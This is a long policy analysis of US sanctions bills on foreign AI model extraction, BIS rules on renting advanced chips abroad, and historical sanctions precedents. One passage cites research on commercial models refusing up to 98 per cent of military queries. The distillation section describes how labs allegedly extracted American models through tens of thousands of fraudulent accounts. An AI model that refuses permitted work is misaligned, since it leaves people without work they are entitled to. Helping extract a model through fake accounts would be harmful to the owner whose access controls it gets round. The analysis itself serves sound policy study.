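Two bills in Congress would sanction foreign companies that copy closed American AI models. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) in April. In June, he offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. Senate's version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, was introduced in August.

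| Clause | House bill, April | House text, June | BLADE Act, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing property | The president may do it, through the State Department | The president may do it | The president must do it |
| Authorised intelligence, law enforcement and national security activity | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Humanitarian trade | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Treaty duties to admit foreigners | Exempt | Exempt | No clause |
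| Waiver | None | None | After a written certification and a report to Congress |

The House bill says the president "may" freeze a company's property, so the president can also decline to do so without explaining that choice to Congress. The bill's lack of a waiver therefore does not make it stricter than the BLADE Act, which requires the freeze and needs a waiver to restore some flexibility.

Under the BLADE Act, the president can waive the freeze, the company's Entity List entry or both. The president must first certify in writing that the waiver is in the national interest and send Congress a report giving the reasons. The report must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The bill sets no waiting period or expiry date, so the president could send the report and sign the waiver on the same day, then leave the waiver in place indefinitely.

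Congress has stricter models for waivers. For example, one amendment on the House Republican Cloakroom list would stop the Pentagon from paying for foreign troops to join exercises. It would allow a waiver only if the defence secretary sent two committees a detailed justification at least 30 days in advance.

The exception for government activity is the same in all three texts and is a bigger gap than the waiver. None of the texts defines "national security" or specifies who must authorise an activity. The phrase plainly covers an undercover purchase by an intelligence agency, and it might also cover a five-year contract for cloud computing. An agency could avoid asking for a waiver by calling its contract a national security activity, and Congress might never hear of it.

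Congress wrote a narrower exemption into the 2026 defence act. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) reports that the act exempts only "authorized intelligence activities" from its limits on American investment abroad. That wording would protect an intelligence agency's front company but not an ordinary Pentagon purchase.

All three exceptions apply only to the freeze. If BIS put a company on the Entity List, an agency would still need a BIS licence or, under the BLADE Act, a presidential waiver to send it controlled servers. The House treaty clause exempts the admission of foreigners, but the bill imposes no travel ban. The drafters probably copied the clause from other sanctions laws.

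The government could also use a licence to avoid the BLADE Act's waiver requirements. Both bills use the 1977 emergency-powers act, under which OFAC grants licences, and their penalty clauses mention licences. OFAC might therefore permit most of a company's business without presidential certification. Congress could prevent this by requiring the same report for any licence with nearly the same effect as a waiver.

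In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026), Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that Congress should state the difference between training on lawfully bought or licensed models and fraudulent copying, which Maldonado considers quite different. The Pentagon wants AI models without usage limits that could block lawful military work, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of relevant military queries. Agencies may be tempted to train their own models to get around such refusals.

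An American agency could not be sanctioned, since both bills apply only to foreign persons. A British contractor working for the agency could be sanctioned if it broke the terms set by an American model's owner. The exception covers "activities of the United States", and it is unclear whether the contractor's work would qualify. Congress could settle this by naming contractors in the exception and requiring them to have the agency's written authority.

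Neither bill was law by early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the House bill on 22 April, after adopting an amendment by Huizenga, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). His June text moved the main assessment from the State Department to Commerce but kept the exceptions. That text does not seem to have reached the House floor; the amendment listed there under his name concerned military technology for Australia and Britain. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Two weeks later, the U.S. Senate sent the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

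### Toshiba and Kongsberg

From 1982 to 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, shipped the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and its rules forbade the sale. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. The scheme came to light after a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985.

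American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. Sceptics replied that Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Congress was furious either way, and some members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba for at least two years. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned the next day, although investigators had not shown that the parent company knew of the sale. Japan raised its maximum prison term for export offences from three years to five. American manufacturers that used Toshiba's components lobbied against the import ban.

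The final sanctions, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988, were much milder. For three years, the US government could not buy from Toshiba Machine or Kongsberg's trading company, and neither company could sell anything in the United States. The two parent companies lost only their sales to the government. Even these limits had exceptions for defence:

- The armed forces could keep buying under existing contracts, including options for more equipment to meet operational needs.
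- They could buy essential items if the president found that no other supplier existed.
- They could buy items that the president found essential under agreements to produce weapons jointly with allies.

The act also exempted spare parts, routine servicing and components that American products needed. These exceptions helped American industry as well as the government, and for Toshiba they probably mattered more than the defence clauses.

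The defence exceptions were quite well designed. Each depended on an existing contract or a specific finding by the president, so an agency could not justify a purchase merely by calling it important. The larger concession was sparing Toshiba Corporation from the import ban, which its American customers had won without any waiver.

The case supports both sides of the argument about flexibility. The resignations and Japan's new law came more than a year before the sanctions, while a broad ban was still possible, so the threat of a ban seems to have done much to bring them about. But other large suppliers could see that a company with enough American customers would probably keep its market. Toshiba did not become a repeat evader, but its own reforms and Japan's tougher law may explain that better than the weakened sanctions.

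### Paying Russia for seats to the space station

The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 restricted American payments to Russia's space agency for work on the International Space Station. Congress wanted the agency to stop companies under its control from helping Iran's missile programme. The president could lift the restriction by finding that Russia was working to prevent such help, and an exception allowed payments in emergencies that threatened the crew's lives.

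The restriction became a problem for NASA after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 and the remaining shuttles stopped flying for more than two years. Russia's Soyuz capsules carried crews to the station and served as its lifeboats. Russia had agreed to provide them for free only until 2006, after which NASA would have to pay for seats.

In November 2005 Congress created an exception for payments needed to meet American obligations under the space-station agreement. It was due to end on 1 January 2012. In September 2008, weeks after Russia's war with Georgia, Congress extended it to July 2016. Congress extended it again in January 2013, to the end of 2020, and later to the end of 2025.

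The shuttle's retirement in 2011 left Soyuz as the only way for NASA to send astronauts to the station. NASA's inspector general counted 70 seats bought for about $3.9 billion, at prices that rose from roughly $21 million to $86 million each. Inflation and higher Russian costs explain part of the increase, but Russia was also in a strong bargaining position because NASA had no alternative.

The sunset forced NASA to return to Congress and explain why it still needed Russia. But members had little choice when they voted in 2008 and 2013, because refusing would have jeopardized American access to a station the United States had largely paid for. NASA's dependence ended only after it had spent billions of dollars helping American companies develop crew capsules. SpaceX flew the first crew in one of these capsules in May 2020.

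There is no good evidence that the exception led Russia to supply more missile technology to Iran, or that a strict payment ban would have led it to supply less. The case does show that an expiry date has little force unless the agency is also paying for a replacement. The agency in this case had no alternative supplier, whereas a company that rents out computing power usually has competitors.

### Whether waivers weaken the threat

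Supporters of flexibility argue that a president who cannot lift a sanction has nothing to offer a company in return for replacing its managers, accepting an outside monitor or naming other smugglers. Officials may also hesitate to name a company if the sanction cannot be lifted. Under the BLADE Act, naming a company as an attacker would automatically trigger a freeze, so an official worried about the consequences could delay the finding. The State Department's late reports under the Nonproliferation Act suggest that such delays are a realistic danger.

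Critics worry that large suppliers will expect to be spared, as ZTE was. A supplier might even sell cheaply to government agencies to make them depend on it. Suppose a diversion would earn a company $10 million, a freeze would cost it $100 million, and it has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and sanctioned. The expected loss is $30 million, which is more than the diversion would earn. If the company expects a free waiver in four cases out of five, the expected loss falls to $6 million (0.3 × 0.2 × $100 million), and the diversion becomes profitable.

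The result is different if the company can get a waiver only by paying, say, $40 million in fines and compliance costs. Its expected loss is then $15.6 million, or 0.3 × (0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $40 million), which is still more than it would earn. The critics are therefore right about free waivers, but a president can keep much of the deterrent by making the company pay for a waiver.

Requiring a separate report for each waiver should not be very burdensome. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect very few additional people and companies, so Congress could probably read all the reports even if every one of them applied for a waiver.

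### A data centre that an agency needs

Suppose Rowan, an imaginary data-centre company in Singapore, owns 20,000 advanced AI chips. A US defence agency rents 2,000 of them for $40 million a year under a contract with two years left. BIS finds that Rowan has diverted chips to China for the second time, and the president decides to freeze the company's property.

A blanket exception for "authorized national security activities" would let the agency continue its contract with Rowan, paying another $80 million over the remaining term, and then renew the contract or rent more chips. Rowan could use the money to repay its lenders or support the rest of its business. If the agency classified its contract, even the committees that wrote the sanction might not know about the payments.

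A better law would exempt undercover work but require a waiver for the computing contract, on terms such as these:

- The waiver covers only payments and maintenance under the existing contract, with no new chips and no renewal.
- It lasts 180 days, and the president can renew it once.
- The agency gives up 500 chips every 90 days and moves that work elsewhere.
- The president certifies that no adequate alternative is available yet, and explains why to the relevant committees 30 days before the waiver begins.
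- Rowan lets inspectors check its chips and discloses the ultimate owners of its customers.

The agency would pay $10 million in the first quarter, then $7.5 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, assuming the price per chip stayed the same. Rowan would receive $25 million in total, less than a third of what it would get under the blanket exception. The agency would also have to pay for replacement capacity, possibly at a higher price.

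The 30-day notice could warn Rowan or leave the agency without computing power while it waits. The law should let the president act at once in an emergency and report within seven days. A classified annex could identify the agency and its work, to keep Rowan from learning how badly the agency needs it and raising the price. The public report should still name Rowan.

A fixed limit could also hurt the agency more than Rowan if no other data centre had enough suitable chips. The agency should test a replacement during the first 180 days and tell Congress early if the move is failing. Congress could then vote on a longer exemption knowing how a refusal would harm the agency, and could fund new capacity in the same bill.

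Adding Rowan to the Entity List might be an easier first step, because the agency could keep renting Rowan's existing chips without an exemption. BIS could license spare parts for the agency's 2,000 chips and refuse them for the other 18,000. The president could freeze Rowan's property once the agency had stopped renting from Rowan, although Rowan would have had until then to move its money.

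## Applying sanctions to firms that rent out restricted chips

If BIS put Rowan, the imaginary data-centre company in Singapore, on the Entity List, the US defence agency could keep renting Rowan's chips, but so could Rowan's Chinese customers. A listing restricts what a company can receive, and Rowan already has its 20,000 chips. A developer in Hangzhou who uses them over the internet imports only the results.

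Listing the developer would not help much either, because a developer that rents computing time doesn't receive any controlled item. The government therefore has to limit the operator's supply of new chips or control how the operator uses the chips it has. BIS tried to do both in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### A limit on computing power for Chinese companies

Under the first part of the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to some data centres abroad. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the data centre supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips those companies can use. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, would exceed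 the limit.

Take Hazel, an imaginary Japanese operator with 5,000 H200s, each rated at about 15,832 TPP.

| What the operator rents to Chinese companies | Total TPP | Over the limit? | Share of the operator's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel: 700 chips in one data centre | 11.1 million | No | 14% |
| Hazel: 760 chips, shared by two Chinese companies | 12.03 million | Yes | 15% |
| Hazel: 400 chips at each of two linked data centres | 12.7 million | Yes | 16% |
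| A smaller operator: 300 of its 500 chips | 4.7 million | No | 60% |

The smaller operator is far below the limit, but its supplier may still need a licence under a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute.

The 12 million limit applies to the number and power of the chips a customer can use, regardless of how long it uses them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s for a year, or about 6.1 million chip-hours, without exceeding the limit, but would exceed it by renting 760 for a week, or about 128,000 chip-hours. The limit is therefore a crude measure of how much training a customer can do, but BIS can check it from contracts and inventories without seeing usage logs.

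A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. BIS adds data centres together only if they are linked, physically or digitally, closely enough to work as one. The customer could run a separate job at each site, and each operator might not know about the other nine rentals. BIS would have to compare the operators' customer lists to find out.

The limit does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Malaysia could therefore try one in Virginia, where American investigators could at least question the operator.

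BIS also exempts compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips to choose which videos people see, but not to generate new videos. The same servers can do both, so BIS will need a way to check what they are running.

### Chips that are already installed

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer", even if the chip never moves. Hazel would therefore need a licence before it increased its Chinese customers' share from 700 chips to 760. According to WilmerHale, American companies that run data centres abroad have to comply as well.

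Suppliers must do much of the checking. A server maker that wants to sell Hazel more machines must get information on how Hazel checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If Hazel doesn't provide enough, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

Operators that were over the limit before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. It is unclear what law they would break by continuing without one. They have not exported anything or changed how they use their chips, and WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that would apply. The Vanguard USA reports that operators without a licence face restrictions on future exports. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but much less so to one that plans to run its current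 servers until they wear out.

BIS may also have exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of items, and BIS had long advised that supplying computing power was none of these. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute to technology that foreign adversaries use through cloud services. With that authority, BIS could presumably require a licence for the rental itself, without describing a new customer as a transfer of hardware. It could then also regulate existing rentals that have not changed.

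Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule in November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The chip measures in the defence package may achieve part of the bill's aim, since Eastland reported that they include provisions against remote access.

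BIS maintains that the 2023 control always covered chips bought for remote use by Chinese companies, and it has told violators to report themselves. This surprised the industry, which had relied on the agency's earlier advice. Rentals that began before 19 November 2026 should not count towards repeat-evader status unless the operator hid its customers, which would also be a fair test for the disputed sales to Chinese subsidiaries. Otherwise, an operator that reported a 2024 rental would have a violation on its record that it could have avoided by keeping quiet.

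### Licences for whole countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if the recipient has no Chinese customers. BIS decides each application individually and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with American investigators. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

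A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report identifying the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft could therefore get chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor nearby would need one, although the 12 million limit would apply to both.

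BIS can investigate American companies more easily, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. But an American address is weak evidence of honesty, since Janford and Earthmade were both American companies. The monthly reports may be more useful than the nationality test because they let BIS compare what suppliers shipped with what it finds at a data centre.

The United Arab Emirates is subject to a separate requirement, with an exception for preapproved parties. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the agency approved licence-free shipments of advanced chips to the Emirati government and certain companies in July. It cited the country's support for American security interests and its promise to match its spending on AI infrastructure in the United States.

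### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, came under investigation in 2024. Commerce Department staff had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to a joint statement by the two departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

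By then Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia products, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. NextShark adds, citing The Next Web, that Megaspeed rented much of this equipment to Alibaba. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives a higher figure of $12 billion, but that figure refers to deals and may include equipment that never arrived.

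Either figure is far above the new limit. If each server in the Earthmade order held eight chips, the price works out at about $35,000 per H100. The limit allows at most 757 H100s, which would cost about $27 million at that price, or roughly 0.6 per cent of $4.6 billion. If Megaspeed still rents Alibaba anything close to the reported share, it will need a licence to continue.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. The six are Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. It did not have to prove that they had already done so, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

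Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally. Alibaba called the listing of Apex, its Singapore unit, "erroneous" and denied any diversion. The listing does not cover Apex's parent, so Alibaba's other companies remain unlisted.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. During that time, a reseller with spare Nvidia servers might have supplied Megaspeed without knowing that the government suspected the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed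 cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

Prosecutors sometimes prefer to delay a public listing because it gives a suspect time to destroy records. That could explain some of the delay, but it is a weaker explanation after May 2025, by which time investigators had approached Megaspeed's main supplier. BIS could have sent letters to other suppliers requiring licences for sales to Megaspeed without publishing the company's name, but nobody has reported that it did.

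Megaspeed is not a repeat evader on the present record because it has no earlier penalty or listing. The November entry would make any later violation count as a repeat under the working definition.

### What the missing Footnote 4 changes

Chris McGuire argued that without Footnote 4, the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's purchases of processors made in Taiwan. Huawei's 2019 listing is a precedent, since TSMC kept making chips for the company afterward.

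BIS rejected his reading. A spokesman, Thomas Wackman, told reporters that it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made. Wackman's statement is slightly too strong, because BIS could still grant a licence.

The regulations support BIS on the main point, that Megaspeed's entry applies to these processors without Footnote 4. Section 734.9(h), the Advanced Computing Foreign Direct Product Rule, already covers them worldwide. No such rule backed the 2019 Huawei listing. National Law Review confirms that BIS kept the rule in November and that a processor covered by it stays covered after a foreign factory builds it into a server. Suppliers therefore need a licence to send Megaspeed the processor or the server, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

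McGuire accepted that the new country rule already required licences for high-end chips in Malaysia and Singapore, and he questioned what Megaspeed's Entity List entry added. The entry means that licence applications are presumed refused instead of being decided case by case. It also applies wherever Megaspeed operates, so it would cover a data centre the company built in Japan, where the country rule would not apply.

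He is right about the weaker foreign-made hardware that Tom's Hardware identified as a gap. That hardware would not let Megaspeed build a new cluster of Blackwell chips, but it could help keep the company's existing servers running. BIS has not explained why it left the footnote out of the entry, and it could add one if it wanted to cover this equipment too.

### What to cut off

An operator with $4.6 billion worth of equipment can do business for years without another delivery. Cutting off its supply of new chips therefore hurts it gradually, as competitors install faster ones. Other measures work sooner but do more harm to customers who had no part in the evasion.

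| What the government cuts off | Effect on installed chips | Effect on innocent tenants |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | They keep running but become outdated | Small at first; they cannot expand with this operator |
| Spare parts, repairs and software updates | They fail one by one | Service becomes less reliable for everyone |
| Loans and dollar payments | They may stop or change hands if the operator goes bankrupt | They may be unable to pay, or lose service suddenly |
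| Restricted customers | They are free for other work | Little, if the operator can replace the lost income |
| Buildings and electricity | They stop at once | They lose service at once |

If 5 per cent of Rowan's chips failed each year and it could not repair or replace them, it would still have about 17,100 of its 20,000 chips working after three years. A repair ban therefore works slowly unless the failures are concentrated in parts that many chips share, such as the network.

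An Entity List entry already restricts a firm's access to American spare parts and some software. BIS can go further with equipment involved in an export violation. For aircraft flown by the Belarusian airline Belavia, it kept a public list of particular planes that nobody could lawfully maintain without permission, and in September 2025 it removed eight of them so that they could be serviced again. A similar list of diverted servers would not affect an operator's lawfully acquired machines, but it would also not easily cover a server that Rowan had imported lawfully and later rented to the wrong customer.

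BIS can also use repair licences to supervise an operator. In August 2025 it said it would license foreign companies to keep running their existing chip factories in China, but not to expand or upgrade them. BIS could offer Rowan the same terms if Rowan let inspectors count the chips and see the customer list. Rowan's honest customers would keep their service, and Rowan would have a reason to let the inspectors in.

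The effects of financial sanctions are harder to control. A data-centre company that borrowed to buy its chips could collapse within months of an asset freeze, and its lenders would then want to sell the servers, for which another front company might bid. In the five countries covered by the new rule, BIS can at least check most buyers, because a local transfer of advanced chips now needs a licence unless the recipient is American. Elsewhere, the government should arrange an approved buyer before it freezes the company's assets.

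Scaring customers away can also backfire. Suppose Rowan rents 6,000 chips to Chinese developers and 14,000 to universities, banks and other companies. If Washington merely warned that dealing with Rowan was risky, the banks would probably leave first. The Chinese developers have fewer places to go, and Rowan might offer them the vacant chips at a discount. Directly limiting Rowan's sales to those developers avoids this and could free up to 6,000 chips for other tenants. Cutting the electricity would stop the same 6,000 chips, but it would also interrupt the 14,000 rented to innocent tenants.

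For a repeat offender, the government should begin by refusing new chips and requiring the operator to end its restricted rentals, while licensing repairs as long as it cooperates. If the operator keeps serving those customers, the loss of future chips hasn't deterred it, and freezing its property becomes easier to justify. Tenants would need perhaps 60 or 90 days to move their data. The grace period in Megaspeed's listing doesn't give them that time, because it covers only goods already in transit.

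### Malaysia and Singapore

The United States can block chips and dollar payments, but only the host country can easily inspect or close a data centre. The day after BIS listed Megaspeed, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. This advice, if followed, could hurt Megaspeed more than the American listing does, because its servers in Malaysia need a building and power every day, but it could also cut off Megaspeed's lawful tenants.

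The ministry pointed out that only two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian companies, and said that nobody would be allowed to use Malaysia to get round export controls. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A server with eight H100s uses roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a data centre that declared 8,000 chips should draw around 10 megawatts for them when busy. If it never drew more than 3 megawatts, inspectors would have a good reason to visit, although the chips might just be idle.

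In February 2025 the minister Tan See Leng told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not condone companies that used their connection with Singapore to evade them. That month prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. Fraud charges can work against a broker who lies about a shipment, but they would not apply to an operator that openly rents chips to a Chinese company.

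Malaysia and Singapore have no obvious interest in ending the rental business, which brings investment and is lawful under their own rules. The Commerce Department tried to change that in the November rule by warning that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Better enforcement could also make licences easier to get, because BIS considers enforcement when it reviews applications. But BIS has not set a standard for removing a country from the list of five, and the Emirates won their approvals partly through investment and military support. A clear standard, such as regular inspections and shared customs records, would give Malaysia and Singapore a better reason to help.

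## Applying sanctions to firms that copy AI models or resell access

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia still has to train its own model on them. It can reduce that work by querying a better American model and training on the answers. It receives only text, so sanctions designed to stop hardware shipments do little to prevent this.

### How extraction works

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, so the control on weights that BIS removed in November would not have prevented distillation. Much distillation is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement by the American developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models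 to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is called model extraction when the teacher's owner has not authorised it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that extraction helps most with post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs specific tasks. Chan expects defences against extraction to affect Chinese labs' intermediate releases first, while limits on rented compute would do more damage to the large training runs behind their flagship models. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that ending extraction would slow Chinese progress without stopping it, because the labs also do their own serious research.

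Extraction is harder to punish than smuggling. A smuggled server has a serial number and a shipping record, and exporting it without a licence is an offence, but no export rule requires a licence for a model's answers. A company that extracts a model usually breaks a contract, although Fedasiuk points out that using invented identities to get access can also be a crime under American computer-fraud and wire-fraud law. The best evidence is in the model owner's logs, and the owner normally competes with the company it is accusing.

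### What American developers allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and, according to Fedasiuk, 3.4 million to Moonshot, leaving only a small share for DeepSeek. Anthropic said that technical data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It identified MiniMax from similar data and the timing of its product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly changed its approach within 24 hours.

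In June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy office worker might have, so an investigator could look at any one of them and see nothing unusual.

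Anthropic's September figure was nearly 200 million exchanges, and the labs it named included Moonshot again and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Google has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to an earlier article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

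Moonshot denies that distillation produced the improvements in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if the lab also used false accounts. None of the three labs named in February had answered when TechInformed reported the accusations. China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless in April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

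Several American companies have reported the same kind of activity, which makes the accusations more credible, but these companies all stand to gain if Washington sanctions their rivals. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents provides more independent evidence. It found that training on American models' outputs had spread from Chinese research into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). The documents show that the technique is common in China, but not that any particular lab opened fraudulent accounts.

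Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that US officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces are weak evidence of extraction unless officials can rule out an innocent source, because a lab that trains on public web pages will also pick up text generated by American models.

### What the two bills define and require

The House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the Senate's BLADE Act define a "model extraction attack" in nearly the same words. It is the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, if the extraction does any one of the following:

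- It gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign party that knowingly and intentionally supplies accounts to users whom the model owner's location rules exclude. The definition does not require the customer to extract anything from the model, so it would cover a company that sold accounts to Chinese students for their homework. It would not cover a service that only disguises users' locations so that they can reach the internet for free expression.

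| Provision | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the attacks | The State Department in the April text, the Commerce Department after an amendment | The Commerce Department, through BIS |
| Deadline for the first assessment | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment |
| Public list | Those that conducted or directed attacks in the past year, shown for up to five years | Those that conducted or directed attacks in the past year |
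| Entity List | The End-User Review Committee votes on whether to add a company | BIS must add the company within 210 days of enactment |
| Related companies | Affiliates, using a 50 per cent ownership test | Subsidiaries owned 50 per cent or more |
| Freezing property | The president may do it | The president must do it, unless a waiver applies |

The bills also differ over past conduct. Under a literal reading of the U.S. House of Representatives text, the committee would vote only on companies that commit or facilitate attacks after Commerce completes its first assessment. The campaigns alleged in 2026 could lead to a freeze but not to that vote, although BIS could still list the labs under its ordinary powers. The U.S. Senate text also covers earlier attacks. If the BLADE Act became law on 1 January 2027 and the assessment confirmed the accusations against Moonshot, BIS would have to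 list the company by 30 July, even if it had stopped extracting.

The BLADE Act could miss some resellers, such as an independent company in Manila that sells accounts to Chinese labs. The company would be a fraudulent account network provider, but the act would sanction a provider only if it is also a "person of concern". That term covers foreign people and companies that have a base, parent or controller in China, Russia or another designated country, or that carry out extraction themselves. To sanction the Manila company, officials might have to show that a Chinese customer directed it. The House bill's clause on the Entity List refers to "entities", so the committee could list the company. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests changing the word to "entities of concern" for consistency, which would create the same gap in the House bill.

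Neither bill is law yet, and neither is among the three chip bills cleared for the defence package. Huizenga's June text of the House bill kept the committee vote on listings.

BIS could list a foreign lab under its ordinary "reasonable cause" standard without waiting for either bill. Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert extraction that amounted to theft. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that BIS had listed no Chinese model company over distillation, and it appears to have listed none since.

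### The White House memorandum and the trade-secret law

The White House science office issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026, the day after the House committee's vote. Its director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum commits the administration to four steps:

- Tell American AI companies who is attempting extraction and how.
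- Help the companies coordinate their defences.
- Develop best practices with them for detecting and stopping extraction.
- Explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

NSTM-4 imposes no sanction and names no legal power that the government would use. IAPS also criticises it for leaving out the link between extraction and advanced chips, including rented ones. The government turned to diplomacy before sanctions. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

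IAPS recommends that the government consider using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The government appears to have first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker accused of buying stolen American hacking tools. It has not announced any sanctions under the act against an AI developer.

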